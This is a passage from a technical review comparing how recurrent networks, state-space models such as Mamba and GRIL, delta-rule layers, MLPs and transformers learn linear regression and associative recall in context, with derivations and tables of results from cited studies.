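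The next table gives the smallest width that reached 0.8 as the number of keys grew. For Mamba-2, width means the number of values in each layer's state.

| Keys | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax transformer | 16 | 10 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Mamba-2 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 | None up to 16,384 |

Mamba-2's state had to quadruple each time the number of keys doubled, much faster than the roughly proportional growth in the theory. Part of this gap is probably a training problem. With 128 keys, a model with a state of 16,384 scored lower than one with 8,192, although the larger model could have left the extra state unused. On the simpler bandit, Mamba-2 did manage 128 keys with a state of 8,192.

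A third version of Mamba-2 had a fixed decay but kept the activation functions on its writes, and it succeeded in the same 8 combinations as the full model. So the input-dependent decay, which the theoretical construction uses for lookup, wasn't necessary in the trained networks, because a nonlinear write could replace it.

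## Reading the weights of small trained recurrent networks

If a small network only adds and multiplies, researchers can work out the function it learned, rather than just compare its predictions with an algorithm's. Zucchet and colleagues did this for their gated recurrent network. Tian and colleagues compared trained and constructed weights for GRIL, the layer with a three-token window. On regression prompts, a single layer of either kind learned one step of gradient descent with nearly the best step size. Layers that use the delta rule predict better on the same task, so they must be doing something other than that one step.

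### Different weights, same function

Checking a trained gated network's weights against the construction rarely works, because many settings of the weights compute the same function. One factor in a gate can be multiplied by a constant if the other is divided by it, and the two factors can swap places. The neurons can also come in any order, and those that hold the query can store a mixture of its coordinates if the output side undoes the mixing. Zucchet and colleagues conclude that recovering the exact weights is nearly impossible.

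Multiplying everything out removes this ambiguity, because all the settings above expand to the same polynomial. Two polynomials agree on every input only if all their coefficients agree. For a four-dimensional token and terms up to degree 4, each output has 70 coefficients to compare.

The comparison uses the network's response to a single token, which acts as both example and query, so it loses some information. Suppose $x$ and $y$ are single numbers. A network that stores $yx$ and multiplies it by the current $x$ outputs $yx^2$ on a single token. A network that stores $x^2$ and multiplies it by the current $y$ gives the same output, but it can't do regression because $y$ is zero in the query token. Zucchet and colleagues therefore also examined which neurons retain information from earlier tokens and what they store.

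The method works only on networks made entirely of sums and products. Mamba also contains exponentials and SiLU functions, which can't be written exactly as polynomials, so its coefficients can't be listed this way.

### Imitating an attention layer

Zucchet and colleagues started with a case where they knew the right answer. They generated a linear attention layer with random weights for four-dimensional tokens and trained a gated network with 100 hidden neurons to reproduce its outputs. They trained the network for almost a million updates on sequences of 32 random tokens, without repeating any, and the final loss was about $5 \times 10^{-8}$.

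Many weights had gone to zero in training, so they then pruned every neuron whose input or output weights were all zero, which left the network's function unchanged. This removed 86 of the 100 hidden neurons and 87 of the 100 products in the output gate. The 14 remaining hidden neurons match exactly the number that the compact construction needs. Ten had a decay $\lambda$ of 1 and kept a running sum, while four had a decay of 0 and held only the current token. Ten running sums are enough to represent the 16 entries of the attention layer's state because four inputs have only ten distinct quadratic terms.

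The researchers fitted linear regressions that predict the attention layer's key-value products from the inputs to the ten memory neurons, and its queries from the inputs to the other four. The regressions left only $4.5 \times 10^{-8}$ and $2.1 \times 10^{-10}$ of the variance unexplained, respectively. This shows little more than that the state is complete, because any ten neurons that receive independent quadratic functions would pass the test, whichever attention layer the network had imitated. Anything specific to this attention layer must come from how the network reads its state.

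The polynomial comparison tests this interpretation of the weights because the recurrent network's polynomial can have degree 4, while the attention layer's has degree 3, so the surplus terms must cancel for the two to match. The relative distance between the two sets of coefficients, averaged over the four outputs, was $3.7 \times 10^{-4}$. This result, the low loss on whole sequences and the clean split between decays of 0 and 1 are together convincing evidence that the recurrent network and the attention layer compute the same function.

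The researchers compared the weights only after this. Once they had sorted the neurons, the weights had almost the same block pattern as the compact construction. The exceptions were three of the 13 remaining products in the output gate. These three summed to a single product of the expected form, with one factor from the memory neurons and the other from the query neurons. Merging them raised the loss slightly, and further training brought it back down.

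To find this solution, training needs about twice as many neurons as the solution itself uses. Training also finds smaller solutions where they exist. With 12-dimensional tokens and attention matrices of rank 6, the loss fell sharply at around 42 neurons, the number given by the low-rank formula, whereas a full-rank attention layer would need 90.

### One gradient step on regression prompts

Zucchet and colleagues next trained the same kind of network directly on in-context regression, with no attention layer to imitate. Each prompt had 12 examples with three-dimensional inputs and outputs, one pair per token, and the network had 80 hidden neurons. For their uniformly distributed inputs, the best step size for one gradient step is

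$$\eta = \frac{1}{12 + 3 - 1/5} \approx 0.0676 .$$

The trained network's loss was 0.0945, compared with 0.0947 for gradient descent with this step size and 0.5 for always answering zero. On a single token, the first output of gradient descent is $\eta\,(x_1^2 + x_2^2 + x_3^2)\,y_1$. The network's coefficients for these three terms, averaged over four runs, were 0.0681, 0.0682 and 0.0682.

For six-dimensional tokens, the polynomial has 210 possible terms per output. Apart from the main three, the coefficients had a combined norm of 0.0064, about 5% of the norm of those three. The match is good, but much looser than in the imitation experiment. Training again found a compressed solution. The network's loss approached that of gradient descent at around 12 neurons, the number in the low-rank construction, rather than the 42 in the plain one.

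The Alignment Forum post *no convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation* criticises the earlier experiments on transformers by von Oswald and colleagues, and its objections are relevant here too. One is that matching predictions don't prove matching algorithms, which comparing coefficients largely addresses. Another is that linear models can express so few functions that a match is "almost a given".

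This second objection is partly right. The gated network could have used any of 210 terms, so it did have alternatives. But Mahankali and colleagues proved that one gradient step is the best a linear attention layer can do on such tasks, so a network that can imitate linear attention, and trains well, should do at least as well as one gradient step. The experiment shows that training can find the necessary products and that the gated network's extra freedom did not produce a noticeably better solution. It is weak evidence that recurrent networks in general tend to learn gradient descent.

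The post also argues that prompts for language models mostly identify a task the model already knows, while a regression prompt supplies a complete dataset to fit. If so, even a perfect match on regression would reveal little about how language models use their examples.

### A different algorithm for associative recall

The same architecture did not use linear attention's method on another task. Zucchet and colleagues gave it eight pairs of symbols, each made up of a cue and its answer, with no symbol in more than one pair. They then gave it one of the cues, and it had to return the matching answer. Linear attention can solve this task exactly by adding up the products of answers and cues. The paper's main text describes the trained networks' algorithm as similar to this, but the evidence in the appendix is more mixed.

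In the network with an output gate, each possible answer had its own memory neuron, which stored a number identifying the cue paired with that answer. For example, suppose the codes for cues A and B are 1 and 2, and the pairs are A–red and B–blue. The neuron for red then holds 1 and the neuron for blue holds 2. When B appears as the query, the output gate computes minus the squared difference between each stored number and 2. This gives −1 for red and 0 for blue, so the network answers blue, which has the higher value.

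The method needs nine neurons for eight pairs, whereas the linear attention construction would need 72. It still writes a product of two functions of the token to the state, but it squares the state when reading from it, which linear attention can't do.

A version with a side gate, which multiplies the state only by functions of the current token, came closer to linear attention. One of its input matrices took input only from the cue and the other only from the answer, and it used the same weights for queries as for keys. But each stored pair also contributed an unwanted negative score, as large as the correct positive one. These negative scores did not change the predictions, because only the highest score counts, so comparing predictions would not have distinguished the model from linear attention, even though the two functions are clearly different.

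### What trained GRILs compute

GRIL has fewer equivalent weight settings than the gated network because the entries of its mixing matrix refer to fixed positions in the window, so reordering them would change the function. Tian and colleagues could therefore plot trained weights next to constructed ones. They trained a single layer from random weights on ten-example prompts that alternate ten-dimensional inputs and outputs. The trained weights for the write, the decays and the read were all close to the constructed ones.

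Over five runs the average loss was 0.206, against 0.207 for one exact gradient step. Tian and colleagues also compared how each prediction responds to small changes in the query, and again found close agreement. As a contrast, they report a loss of 0.114 for one step of the Newton–Raphson method. (A full Newton step would solve a noise-free linear problem exactly, so this is presumably a damped or approximate version.)

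They also changed the scale of the inputs after training. If every input in a prompt doubles, the right answer doubles too, but the prediction after one gradient step becomes eight times as large. GRIL's loss followed that of gradient descent as the scale changed. But in a layer without activation functions or constant terms, every prediction is a sum of products of three values from the prompt, so it grows eightfold whatever the weights are. The test therefore adds little evidence beyond the agreement at the original scale.

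The results for several layers fit the construction less well. Tian and colleagues compared trained GRILs with ordinary gradient descent, using the best step size for each step, and with GD++, a variant by von Oswald and colleagues that also transforms the inputs between steps to reduce their overlap.

| Layers or steps | Gradient descent | Trained GRIL | GD++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.156 | 0.141 | 0.108 |
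| 3 | 0.132 | 0.111 | 0.088 |
| 4 | 0.118 | 0.092 | 0.076 |

Trained stacked GRILs beat multi-step gradient descent at every depth, although Tian and colleagues describe them as reproducing it. The gap grows from 0.015 to 0.025. They also argue that any model that beats one gradient step must implement a different algorithm. By the same reasoning, the deeper GRILs have learned an algorithm that lies between the two references or resembles neither.

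On nonlinear tasks, where the construction is only approximate, they compared a fully trained GRIL with one whose recurrent part they fixed to the construction, training only a small feedforward network. In classification with two or three classes, the two models had similar losses and responded to changes in the input in similar directions, but their weights and the sizes of their predictions often differed. They also had similar losses when fitting sine waves, but this test is weak because a single hidden number determines both the height and the phase of each wave, and a model could estimate that number in many ways.

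### What delta-rule layers do instead

Tian and colleagues trained DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet on the same regression task, with short convolutions over two to four tokens. A three-token convolution gives these models access to the same information as GRIL's window. The table lists their best losses alongside those of several standard algorithms.

| Method | Squared error |
|---|---|
| Always zero | 0.411 |
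| One batch gradient step | 0.207 |
| GRIL, one layer | 0.206 |
| Online gradient descent, one pass | 0.160 |
| DeltaNet, one layer | 0.154–0.158 |
| Gated DeltaNet, one layer | 0.152–0.155 |
| Ten batch gradient steps | 0.105 |
| GRIL, four layers | 0.092 |
| Gated DeltaNet, four layers | 0.040 |
| DeltaNet, four layers | 0.030–0.031 |
| Least squares | 0.000 |

The delta-rule models clearly aren't taking one batch step. With one layer, their losses are close to that of online gradient descent, which the delta rule would compute if the keys were the inputs and the values were the answers. For ten-dimensional uniform inputs, an online step of the best constant size multiplies the expected squared error by $1 - 1/10.8$ per example. Ten examples leave 38% of the initial error of 0.411, or about 0.156, which supports the comparison with online descent because it is in the middle of DeltaNet's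 range.

This is still only a match between average losses. With alternating tokens, the delta rule also tends to store the irrelevant pairs described earlier. The trained models must somehow limit the effect of these pairs, but Tian and colleagues report only the models' losses.

The argument for GRIL's batch update relies on the two gradient-descent baselines, where ten batch steps have lower error than ten online steps. However, each batch step uses all ten examples, while each online step uses only one. When both methods use every example once, online gradient descent has the lower error, by 0.160 to 0.207. GRIL matches the textbook algorithm because a single additive layer can't do better, while DeltaNet can correct its errors and so differs from that algorithm.

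A closer comparison uses individual errors instead of their average. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) make this comparison for transformers and the LSTM in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*. They record the errors of a model and a known algorithm after each example in a prompt, then compute the cosine similarity between the two lists of errors, where 1 means the lists are proportional.

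| Algorithm | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative Newton's method | 0.991 | 0.920 |
| Batch gradient descent | 0.957 | 0.916 |
| Online gradient descent | 0.806 | 0.954 |

The transformer most resembles iterative Newton's method, which repeatedly improves an estimate of the matrix inverse in the least-squares formula. The LSTM is closest to online gradient descent, which fits the idea that recurrent networks tend to learn online methods, but its three similarity scores are close together. All such scores start high because most methods predict something near zero when they have seen only a few examples, so they make nearly the same errors.

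Fu and colleagues also recover a model's implicit weight vector by fixing the examples and fitting a linear function to the model's predictions for many queries. One could use this method to test directly whether DeltaNet corrects its errors. Repeating an example would be more informative than changing the order of the examples, because only an additive layer would write the same amount the second time. Changing the order wouldn't be enough, since order also matters in Jiang and colleagues' trained Mamba layer, where older examples fade.

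It is harder to say what the four-layer models do. Tumma, Loo and Rus (2026), in *Preconditioned DeltaNet*, show that batch and online methods become identical once they take full account of the overlap between keys. Let $P_t$ be the inverse of $\sum_{i \le t} k_i k_i^\top + \lambda I$, where $\lambda$ is now a small penalty on large weights. Linear attention gives the exact least-squares answer, with this penalty, if it multiplies each query by $P_t$, as in MesaNet. DeltaNet gives the same answer if it reads with the ordinary key but writes along a corrected one:

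$$S_t = S_{t-1} + (v_t - S_{t-1}k_t)\,\tilde{k}_t^\top, \qquad \tilde{k}_t = \frac{P_{t-1}k_t}{1 + k_t^\top P_{t-1}k_t} .$$

In the earlier example, the keys $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$ had the values 1 and 2, and the plain delta rule damaged the first association while storing the second. With a negligible penalty, the corrected write key for the second pair is $(0, 1.25)$. The error is still 1.4, so the layer adds $(0, 1.75)$ and reaches the least-squares state, $(1, 1.75)$. Recall of the first value stays perfect because the write no longer changes the first coordinate.

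A loss of 0.030 is low enough that the four-layer models may be approximating least squares. They could do so by either method, and the closer a model's predictions are to the exact answer, the harder it is to tell from them which method it used. To find out, researchers would have to examine what each layer writes to its state.

### GRIL as a language model

To check that GRIL is useful outside regression, Tian and colleagues trained it on WikiText-103. They trained the other models in the table with the same tokenizer and a similar training budget, and all have between 124 and 134 million parameters. TTT-Linear is a test-time training layer with a linear state.

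| Model | Test perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet-2 | 15.10 |
| Mamba-2 | 15.77 |
| GRIL, input-dependent decay | 16.77 |
| TTT-Linear | 17.51 |
| GRIL, fixed decay | 17.62 |

GRIL works as a language model but is not among the best. The version closest to the construction, which has fixed decay, ranks last. The better version also starts with smaller output weights and has an extra normalisation step, so the difference in decay may not fully explain the improvement.

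In separate runs with slightly smaller models, a window of three tokens gave a perplexity of 17.64, compared with 18.16 for ten tokens and 19.88 for fifty. The advantage of a short window can't come from the need to hold one $(x, y)$ pair and the next input, since ordinary text has no such pattern. On a recall task with 131,000 tokens, GRIL averaged 99.9% accuracy over ten runs and Mamba 99.5%, so the layer can store and retrieve associations over long contexts. Tian and colleagues did not examine the language models' weights, so it is unknown whether these models still write anything like the gradient of a prediction error.

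## Are multiplications, rather than attention, what the algorithm needs?

The single-layer networks that learned one gradient step all multiply an answer by its input when they write to the state, and multiply the state by the query when they read from it. Linear attention does the same. For one-step gradient descent, attention therefore matters essentially only as one way of doing these multiplications, and some short proofs support this. In-context regression in general does not require this pair of multiplications, since some networks learn it without them.

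### A prediction of degree three

Each term of the one-step prediction, $\eta\, y_i\,(x_i^\top x_q)$, is a sum of products of an answer, a coordinate of its input and a coordinate of the query, so the prediction is a polynomial of degree three in the numbers in the prompt. Adding and rescaling never raise the degree. One multiplication can reach degree two, and a second, applied to the result, can reach three or four.

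A network that only adds and rescales can't do the task at all. However many layers it has, its prediction has the form

$$\hat y_q = c + a_q^\top x_q + \sum_i \big(a_i^\top x_i + b_i y_i\big).$$

In the standard task, the hidden weights $w$ and all the inputs are independent and have mean zero. The target $y_q = w^\top x_q$ then has mean zero and no correlation with anything on the right-hand side:

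$$\mathbb{E}[y_q x_q] = \mathbb{E}[x_q x_q^\top]\,\mathbb{E}[w] = 0, \quad \mathbb{E}[y_q x_i] = 0, \quad \mathbb{E}[y_q y_i] = \mathbb{E}[x_q]^\top\, \mathbb{E}[w w^\top]\, \mathbb{E}[x_i] = 0 .$$

The cross term in the squared error therefore vanishes, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat y_q - y_q)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}[\hat y_q^2] + \mathbb{E}[y_q^2] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[y_q^2].$$

The right-hand side is the error from always answering zero, so no linear network can beat that.

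The zero means matter because, without them, a linear layer can reduce the error while ignoring the query. Suppose the inputs are single numbers with mean 1 and variance 1, and $w$ has variance 1. The average of many past answers is then close to $w$, and a linear layer that predicts this average halves the error, from 2 to 1.

A single multiplication doesn't help either if the distributions are symmetric around zero, as in the usual Gaussian and uniform versions of the task. Changing the sign of one variable at a time shows which products of prompt entries can correlate with the target.

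| Change the sign of | What else changes sign | A useful term must contain |
|---|---|---|
| $w$ | The target and every $y_i$ | An odd number of answers |
| $x_q$ | The target | An odd number of query coordinates |
| $x_i$ | $y_i$, but not the target | An even number of factors from example $i$ |

A useful term contains an odd number of answers, so some example contributes an odd number of them and must then also contribute at least one input coordinate. The simplest useful term is therefore the product of an answer, a coordinate of the same example's input, and a coordinate of the query, as in the gradient step. The total degree of a useful term is always odd, so terms of degree two or four are useless. The next useful terms have degree five, such as $y_i\,(x_i^\top x_j)(x_j^\top x_q)$, which appears in the second step of gradient descent.

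Useless terms are also uncorrelated with the useful ones, so they can't help by cancelling noise. Any network whose output is a polynomial of degree four or less therefore does best with a weighted sum of the degree-three terms, which is a weighted and preconditioned gradient step. The gated network of Zucchet and colleagues is one such network, and although it could have used many other terms on regression prompts, none would have lowered its loss. So once training has succeeded, its match with gradient descent follows from the limit on its degree.

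The first product also has to come before the recurrence, unless the state is as large as the prompt. With a smaller state, a linear recurrence can't store the inputs and answers in separate totals and compute the sum of $y_i x_i$ afterwards. For example, if there are $N$ examples in which $x_i$ and $y_i$ are single numbers, and the state holds fewer than $2N$ numbers, some changes to the examples change the sum without changing the state.

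Neither attention nor a recurrent state is necessary for any of this. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) analyses a gated convolution, which multiplies a linear function of each token by a filtered version of the sequence. Without the bias terms, the layer is

$$o = W_{\text{out}}\big[(W_{\text{gate}}\,u) \odot \text{Conv}(W_{\text{in}}\,u)\big].$$

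One such layer can multiply two entries of a token exactly, and stacks of them can run gradient descent or Newton's method on least squares exactly. When each token holds a full pair, two layers are enough for one gradient step. The first forms the products $y_i x_i$, and the second sums them with a filter of ones and multiplies the total by the query.

The paper also proves that one layer of causal softmax attention cannot exactly square the entries of its input. This is because the first token in a sequence can attend only to itself, so its softmax weight is always 1 and the layer's output there is a linear function of the token. Softmax attention does multiply between tokens, but the normalisation prevents an exact product.

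### How other non-linearities replace a product

A product doesn't have to come from a gate. The identity $4ab = (a+b)^2 - (a-b)^2$, which gave approximate products from tanh units earlier, works with most smooth activation functions, because over a small range a curve looks like a parabola. With Mamba's activation function, for instance, $s(z) = \text{SiLU}(z) + \text{SiLU}(-z)$ is close to $z^2/2$ for small $z$, so

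$$ab \approx \tfrac12\big[s(a+b) - s(a-b)\big].$$

For 0.3 and 0.2 this gives 0.0587, close to the correct 0.06, but for 3 and 2 it gives 2.24 instead of 6. A network can stay in the accurate range by shrinking the inputs and enlarging the result, but enlarging the result also enlarges any errors.

The algorithm therefore strictly needs only a non-linearity before the sum and another after it. Gates provide these with relatively few units and weights. One gate unit gives an exact product at any scale, while the recipe above uses four SiLU units for an approximate one. A gate with $n$ inputs and $n$ outputs has $2n^2$ weights and gives $n$ products. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) alternates matrix multiplications with elementwise activation functions. With one hidden layer and the same number of weights, it has only $n$ hidden units, which would give $n/4$ products by this recipe.

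### Removing the multiplications

Zucchet and colleagues made this comparison with the LRU, whose standard version has a gate after the recurrence but none before it. They trained several versions to imitate a linear attention layer with six-dimensional tokens, and separately to do in-context regression. The networks had a linear embedding, one or two recurrent layers and a linear readout.

Adding an input gate made the LRU much better at both tasks. Replacing the gates with MLPs of the same size made it much worse at both, as expected from the count of products, though a larger MLP might perform as well as the gates. The regression test may also have exaggerated the difference, because it drew the hidden weights with twice the variance used in training. Unlike an exact product, an approximation tuned to a narrower range may be less accurate at the new scale.

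The simplified gated network imitated attention about as well when its diagonal recurrence was replaced with a dense one, in which every coordinate of the state can feed into every other. The algorithm only needs the recurrence to keep a running sum, and both kinds can do that.

Tian and colleagues removed parts of GRIL, the layer with a three-token window, and trained what remained on ten-example regression prompts. They also trained three standard architectures, including S5, a close relative of S4, and Griffin, which combines gated linear recurrences with attention.

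| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| GRIL | 0.206 |
| GRIL without the window | 0.414 |
| GRIL without the multiplicative read | 0.414 |
| GRIL without either | 0.414 |
| S5, one to six layers | 0.426 |
| Mamba, one to four layers | 0.413–0.539 |
| Griffin, one or two layers | 0.411–0.749 |
| Always zero (estimate) | 0.42 |

Tian and colleagues describe each removal as roughly doubling the loss, but comparison with the last row is more informative. For ten examples with ten-dimensional uniform inputs, the best single gradient step has 49.5% of the loss of always answering zero, so its loss of 0.207 implies an always-zero loss of about 0.42. The reduced GRILs, at 0.414, therefore learned essentially nothing useful, as expected from the sign argument. Without the multiplicative read, the output has only degree two. Without the window, the layer can multiply a token only by itself, so it writes $x_i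 x_i^\top$ and $y_i y_i^\top$ but never $y_i x_i^\top$. The product with the query then has degree three, but it contains an even number of answers.

Removing the window therefore removes the pairing of $x$ and $y$ rather than multiplication. A version of the test with single-number answers comes closer to removing multiplication, because its tokens normally contain the precomputed product $y_i x_i$. Removing either this product or the multiplicative read raised the loss from 0.209 to 0.426.

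The results for the three standard architectures are harder to interpret. S5's loss was 0.426 at every depth, about what a purely linear stack would get. But S5 normally has a gated activation after each recurrence, which should let a deep stack form the products. Mamba multiplies in every layer, and Griffin has attention as well, yet neither did noticeably better than always predicting zero. Several configurations did clearly worse, and these must be failures of training, because any of these networks could output zero by setting its output weights to zero. Adding a linear projection improved both architectures, although it adds no multiplications. Training may therefore fail to use the right operations even when an architecture has them, so a poor score from an unfamiliar architecture is weak evidence that it lacks them.

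### S4 in a Mamba block

Mamba has several sources of multiplication, and Park, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Can Mamba Learn How to Learn?*, separated one of them, selection, from the others. They trained three deep networks, a stack of S4 layers, S4-Mamba and Mamba, on 20-dimensional linear regression with up to 41 points per prompt. S4-Mamba kept the structure of the Mamba block but replaced the selective recurrence with S4, whose coefficients are the same for every token. They matched the three networks at sizes from about 0.4 million to 90 million parameters by making the plain S4 networks 1.75 times as wide.

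Mamba did best and plain S4 worst. S4-Mamba performed much closer to Mamba than to S4, so selection added little. Park and colleagues conclude that gating and the way the layers are stacked matter more than selection for this task. Selection made a bigger difference for harder functions, such as decision trees and small neural networks.

The result makes sense because S4-Mamba can approximate a gradient step within one block. Its short convolution combines $x_i$ and $y_i$, and the SiLU that follows can approximate their products. S4 sums these products, and the output gate multiplies the sum by the query. Selection would make the first product exact, but a deep network has other ways to improve its accuracy.

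But the experiment doesn't show that the gate was responsible, because moving from S4 to S4-Mamba also changes the order of the operations and adds the short convolution. In another test, the answer is the product of two unknown coordinates of an input whose entries are all $1$ or $-1$. S4-Mamba learned this task about as well as Mamba, and Park and colleagues mention the convolution as a possible explanation.

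Jiang and colleagues conclude that S4 cannot truly learn in context and that selection is essential. Their argument doesn't conflict with these results, because it concerns a single S4 layer without gates or activation functions. By the proof above, such a layer couldn't do better than always answering zero, even with a linear embedding and readout around it.

Jiang and colleagues are right about the layer they describe, but their conclusion doesn't extend to S4 in a deep network. They compare S4 with a reduced Mamba layer in which selection is the only source of products. Their analysis keeps the decay constant, so the important part of selection is that $B_t$ and $C_t$ depend on the token. The lookup experiments of Arda and colleagues are consistent with this, since Mamba-2 did equally well with a fixed decay as long as its writes stayed non-linear.

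### Learning regression without this algorithm

So far the evidence favours multiplication. But when Zucchet and colleagues compared the GRU, the LSTM and several LRUs on regression, the GRU did best, even though it has no gate that can multiply a key by a value without also erasing part of the state. Given enough parameters, the non-linear networks (the GRU and the LSTM) beat one gradient step, whose loss on this task is 19% of the loss from always answering zero.

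The GRU's success counts against the idea that a network does well at regression to the extent that it resembles linear attention. It isn't evidence against the need for multiplication, because the GRU also multiplies. A GRU's sigmoid and tanh functions free it from the limit of degree four, and what it writes can depend on what it has already stored. Both would allow it to correct its errors, which a single linear attention layer can't do. Whether the trained GRUs did this is unknown, because the comparison covers only their losses.

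By contrast, one LSTM layer can approximate linear attention as closely as desired, but training did not find that solution, and the LSTM imitated attention about as badly as the GRU. Based on what each network can represent, one would have expected the LSTM to do better than the GRU at both tasks. Overall, activation functions made the networks worse at imitating attention and better at regression. Among the LRUs, though, the versions that imitated attention well were also better at regression, so resembling attention does seem to help when the rest of the architecture stays the same.

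A network can even solve noise-free regression without forming $y_i x_i$. For each of its decay rates, a linear recurrence keeps a weighted sum of the inputs and a matching weighted sum of the answers. Because each answer is $w^\top x_i$, each weighted sum of answers equals $w^\top$ times the matching sum of inputs. With $d$ different decay rates, this gives $d$ equations for the $d$ unknown entries of $w$.

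In the three-example prompt from earlier, the inputs are $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$, with answers 2, 1 and 3. A coordinate without decay gives each example a weight of 1, and one that halves at every step gives them weights of $1/4$, $1/2$ and 1. The two equations are

$$2w_1 + 2w_2 = 6, \qquad 1.25\,w_1 + 1.5\,w_2 = 4,$$

and their solution is $w = (2, 1)$, the right answer. For the query $(1, 2)$ this predicts exactly 4, while one gradient step with $\eta = 1/3$ predicts 4.33. The recurrence here is as plain as S4's, and all the non-linear work comes afterwards, in solving the equations and applying the result to the query. With noisy answers the method is less accurate than least squares, because it compresses all the examples into $d$ equations. It is only a possibility, and a trained network may never use it. But it means that a product before the recurrence is a requirement of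 gradient descent and not of the task.

MLPs are even further from attention, with no gates and no state. In *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, Tong and Pehlevan (2024) trained MLPs, transformers and MLP-Mixers on noisy linear regression with eight-dimensional inputs. A Mixer alternates between an MLP that works on each token separately and another that works across positions. With enough computation, all three came close to the optimal error for this task, which ridge regression achieves with the best possible penalty. Transformers did modestly better when computation was limited.

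The MLPs did more than memorise tasks. When Tong and Pehlevan trained on tasks whose hidden weights came from a small fixed pool, every architecture memorised the pool and failed on new weights. As the pool grew, each switched to a method that also worked on new weights, though the MLPs needed a somewhat larger pool than the transformer.

The MLPs' near-optimal error rules out a single gradient step as their method. With 16 noise-free Gaussian examples in eight dimensions, the best single step would leave 36% of the error from always answering zero, while least squares would leave none. The MLPs could be taking several steps or doing something unrelated to gradient descent, and we can't tell which from their losses. Success at learning regression in context is therefore not evidence that a network does it by gradient descent, except in networks that can't do anything better, such as those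 limited to degree four.

With more than 26 examples in the prompt, MLPs failed to learn in context and did about as well as always answering zero. Unlike attention and recurrent layers, an ordinary MLP has separate weights for every position, so it must learn to combine $x_i$ and $y_i$ separately for each example. To take one gradient step with 16 examples, it would need 128 products of an answer and an input coordinate, or 512 hidden units by the SiLU recipe, before processing the query. A recurrent layer learns the product once and applies it at every step. Mixers also reuse one MLP for all tokens, and they stayed near the optimum even with long prompts. On this task, long prompts therefore seem to require an operation that the network shares across positions, though not necessarily attention or an explicit multiplication.

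Gates don't guarantee in-context learning either. Tong and Pehlevan cite a 2022 study by Chan and colleagues in which LSTMs failed to learn an in-context classification task under conditions where a transformer succeeded.

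## Mamba and transformers trained on the same function classes

Mamba predicts about as well as a transformer of the same size on in-context linear regression. This result dates from 2024, and later comparisons agree. The two architectures differ more on harder tasks. Mamba is much worse at recalling vectors, while transformers struggle with a parity task unless they also train on other tasks. These results are not strong evidence that either model learns in context by gradient descent, because these deep models predict far better than one gradient step could, and several algorithms would make the same errors.

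### Nine tasks at equal compute

Park and colleagues trained each model from scratch on a single task, usually for 500,000 updates with 64 prompts each, and tested it on 1,280 new prompts. They matched the architectures by number of parameters and then compared models trained with the same amount of computation.

| Task | Input dimensions | Examples per prompt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 20 | 41 | Level |
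| Sparse regression (3 nonzero weights) | 20 | 101 | Level |
| Two-layer neural network, 100 hidden units | 20 | 101 | Level |
| Decision tree of depth 4 | 20 | 101 | Transformer better |
| Regression, 50% varying outliers | 20 | 101 | Transformer better |
| Regression, 90% identical outliers | 20 | 512 | Mamba better |
| Sparse parity | 10 | 140 | Only Mamba learns it |
| Neural network with its hidden values shown | 10 | 101 | Level |
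| Vector recall | 20 | 32 pairs | Transformer much better |

In the task with identical outliers, about 461 of the 512 examples are copies of one misleading pair, an input of all ones with the answer 1. A gradient step that weights all examples equally would fail badly here, because the copies add 461 to every coordinate of the sum of $y_i x_i$, while the clean examples add about 51 times the true weight, and that weight is typically around 1. Mamba could use selection to skip the repeated pair. But S4, which has no selection, also did well when trained on this task and tested on prompts without outliers, so selection may not be the whole explanation. Later layers could instead learn to subtract the copies' contribution, since each copy adds the same amount.

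The varying outliers are harder to recognise because each one is a new random combination of two directions perpendicular to the hidden weights. Park and colleagues reported a tie on this task in the first version of their paper, but in the published version Mamba performs worse at equal compute.

Even when the two architectures perform about equally well, the result depends on how they are trained. When Park and colleagues repeated linear regression with the optimiser settings usual for language models, Mamba improved considerably more than the transformer. Small differences in these comparisons are therefore weak evidence about the architectures.

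### Vector recall and MambaFormer

The recall task is multi-query associative recall with random unit vectors as keys and values. Each prompt has 32 pairs, followed by 4 or 16 queries. The table gives the squared error of four-layer models at two widths. Always answering zero would give an error of 1.

| Model | 4 queries, width 64 | 4 queries, width 128 | 16 queries, width 64 | 16 queries, width 128 |
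|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 0.864 | 0.164 | 0.723 | 0.150 |
| Mamba with one attention layer | 0.0199 | 0.0137 | 0.00154 | 0.000059 |
| Transformer without position signals | 0.00114 | 0.000087 | 0.000076 | 0.000056 |
| Transformer | 0.0000052 | 0.0000009 | 0.000040 | 0.0000002 |
| MambaFormer | 0.0000073 | 0.0000034 | 0.000010 | 0.0000004 |

At width 64, Mamba is only slightly better than always answering zero. Park and colleagues attribute this to its fixed-size state, as the memory bounds described earlier would suggest. A single Mamba layer with the usual 16 state coordinates per channel can store only 16 orthogonal keys. But doubling the width cut the error by a factor of about five without changing that number, so Mamba must have other ways to store the pairs, perhaps by spreading them over several layers.

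One attention layer in the middle of the network removes most of the error. Since Mamba and the transformer each did better on some of the nine tasks, Park and colleagues also tested two hybrids that alternate attention with Mamba blocks. The Standard Hybrid is a transformer with Mamba blocks in place of its MLPs. MambaFormer adds another Mamba block at the start and drops the positional encoding, which marks each token's position for attention. The encoding is unnecessary because a recurrence already depends on the order of its inputs. MambaFormer matched the better of Mamba and the transformer on all nine tasks. With identical outliers, a small MambaFormer matched models that had used nearly five times as much training compute.

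The position of the first Mamba block matters most for sparse parity. MambaFormer learned this task about as quickly as Mamba, while the Standard Hybrid took much longer. Park and colleagues also put a single Mamba block in front of an ordinary transformer without positional encoding. This model learned parity almost as efficiently as Mamba, although it had fewer Mamba blocks than the Standard Hybrid.

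They leave the reason open. One possibility is that the first block's convolution and gate combine neighbouring tokens and multiply their entries, so that attention receives the products it needs.

### Have transformers' failures on sparse parity held up?

In sparse parity, described in the previous section, the answer is the product of two input entries, each 1 or −1, and the model isn't told which two. Each input here has ten entries, so the model must find the right pair among 45 possible pairs.

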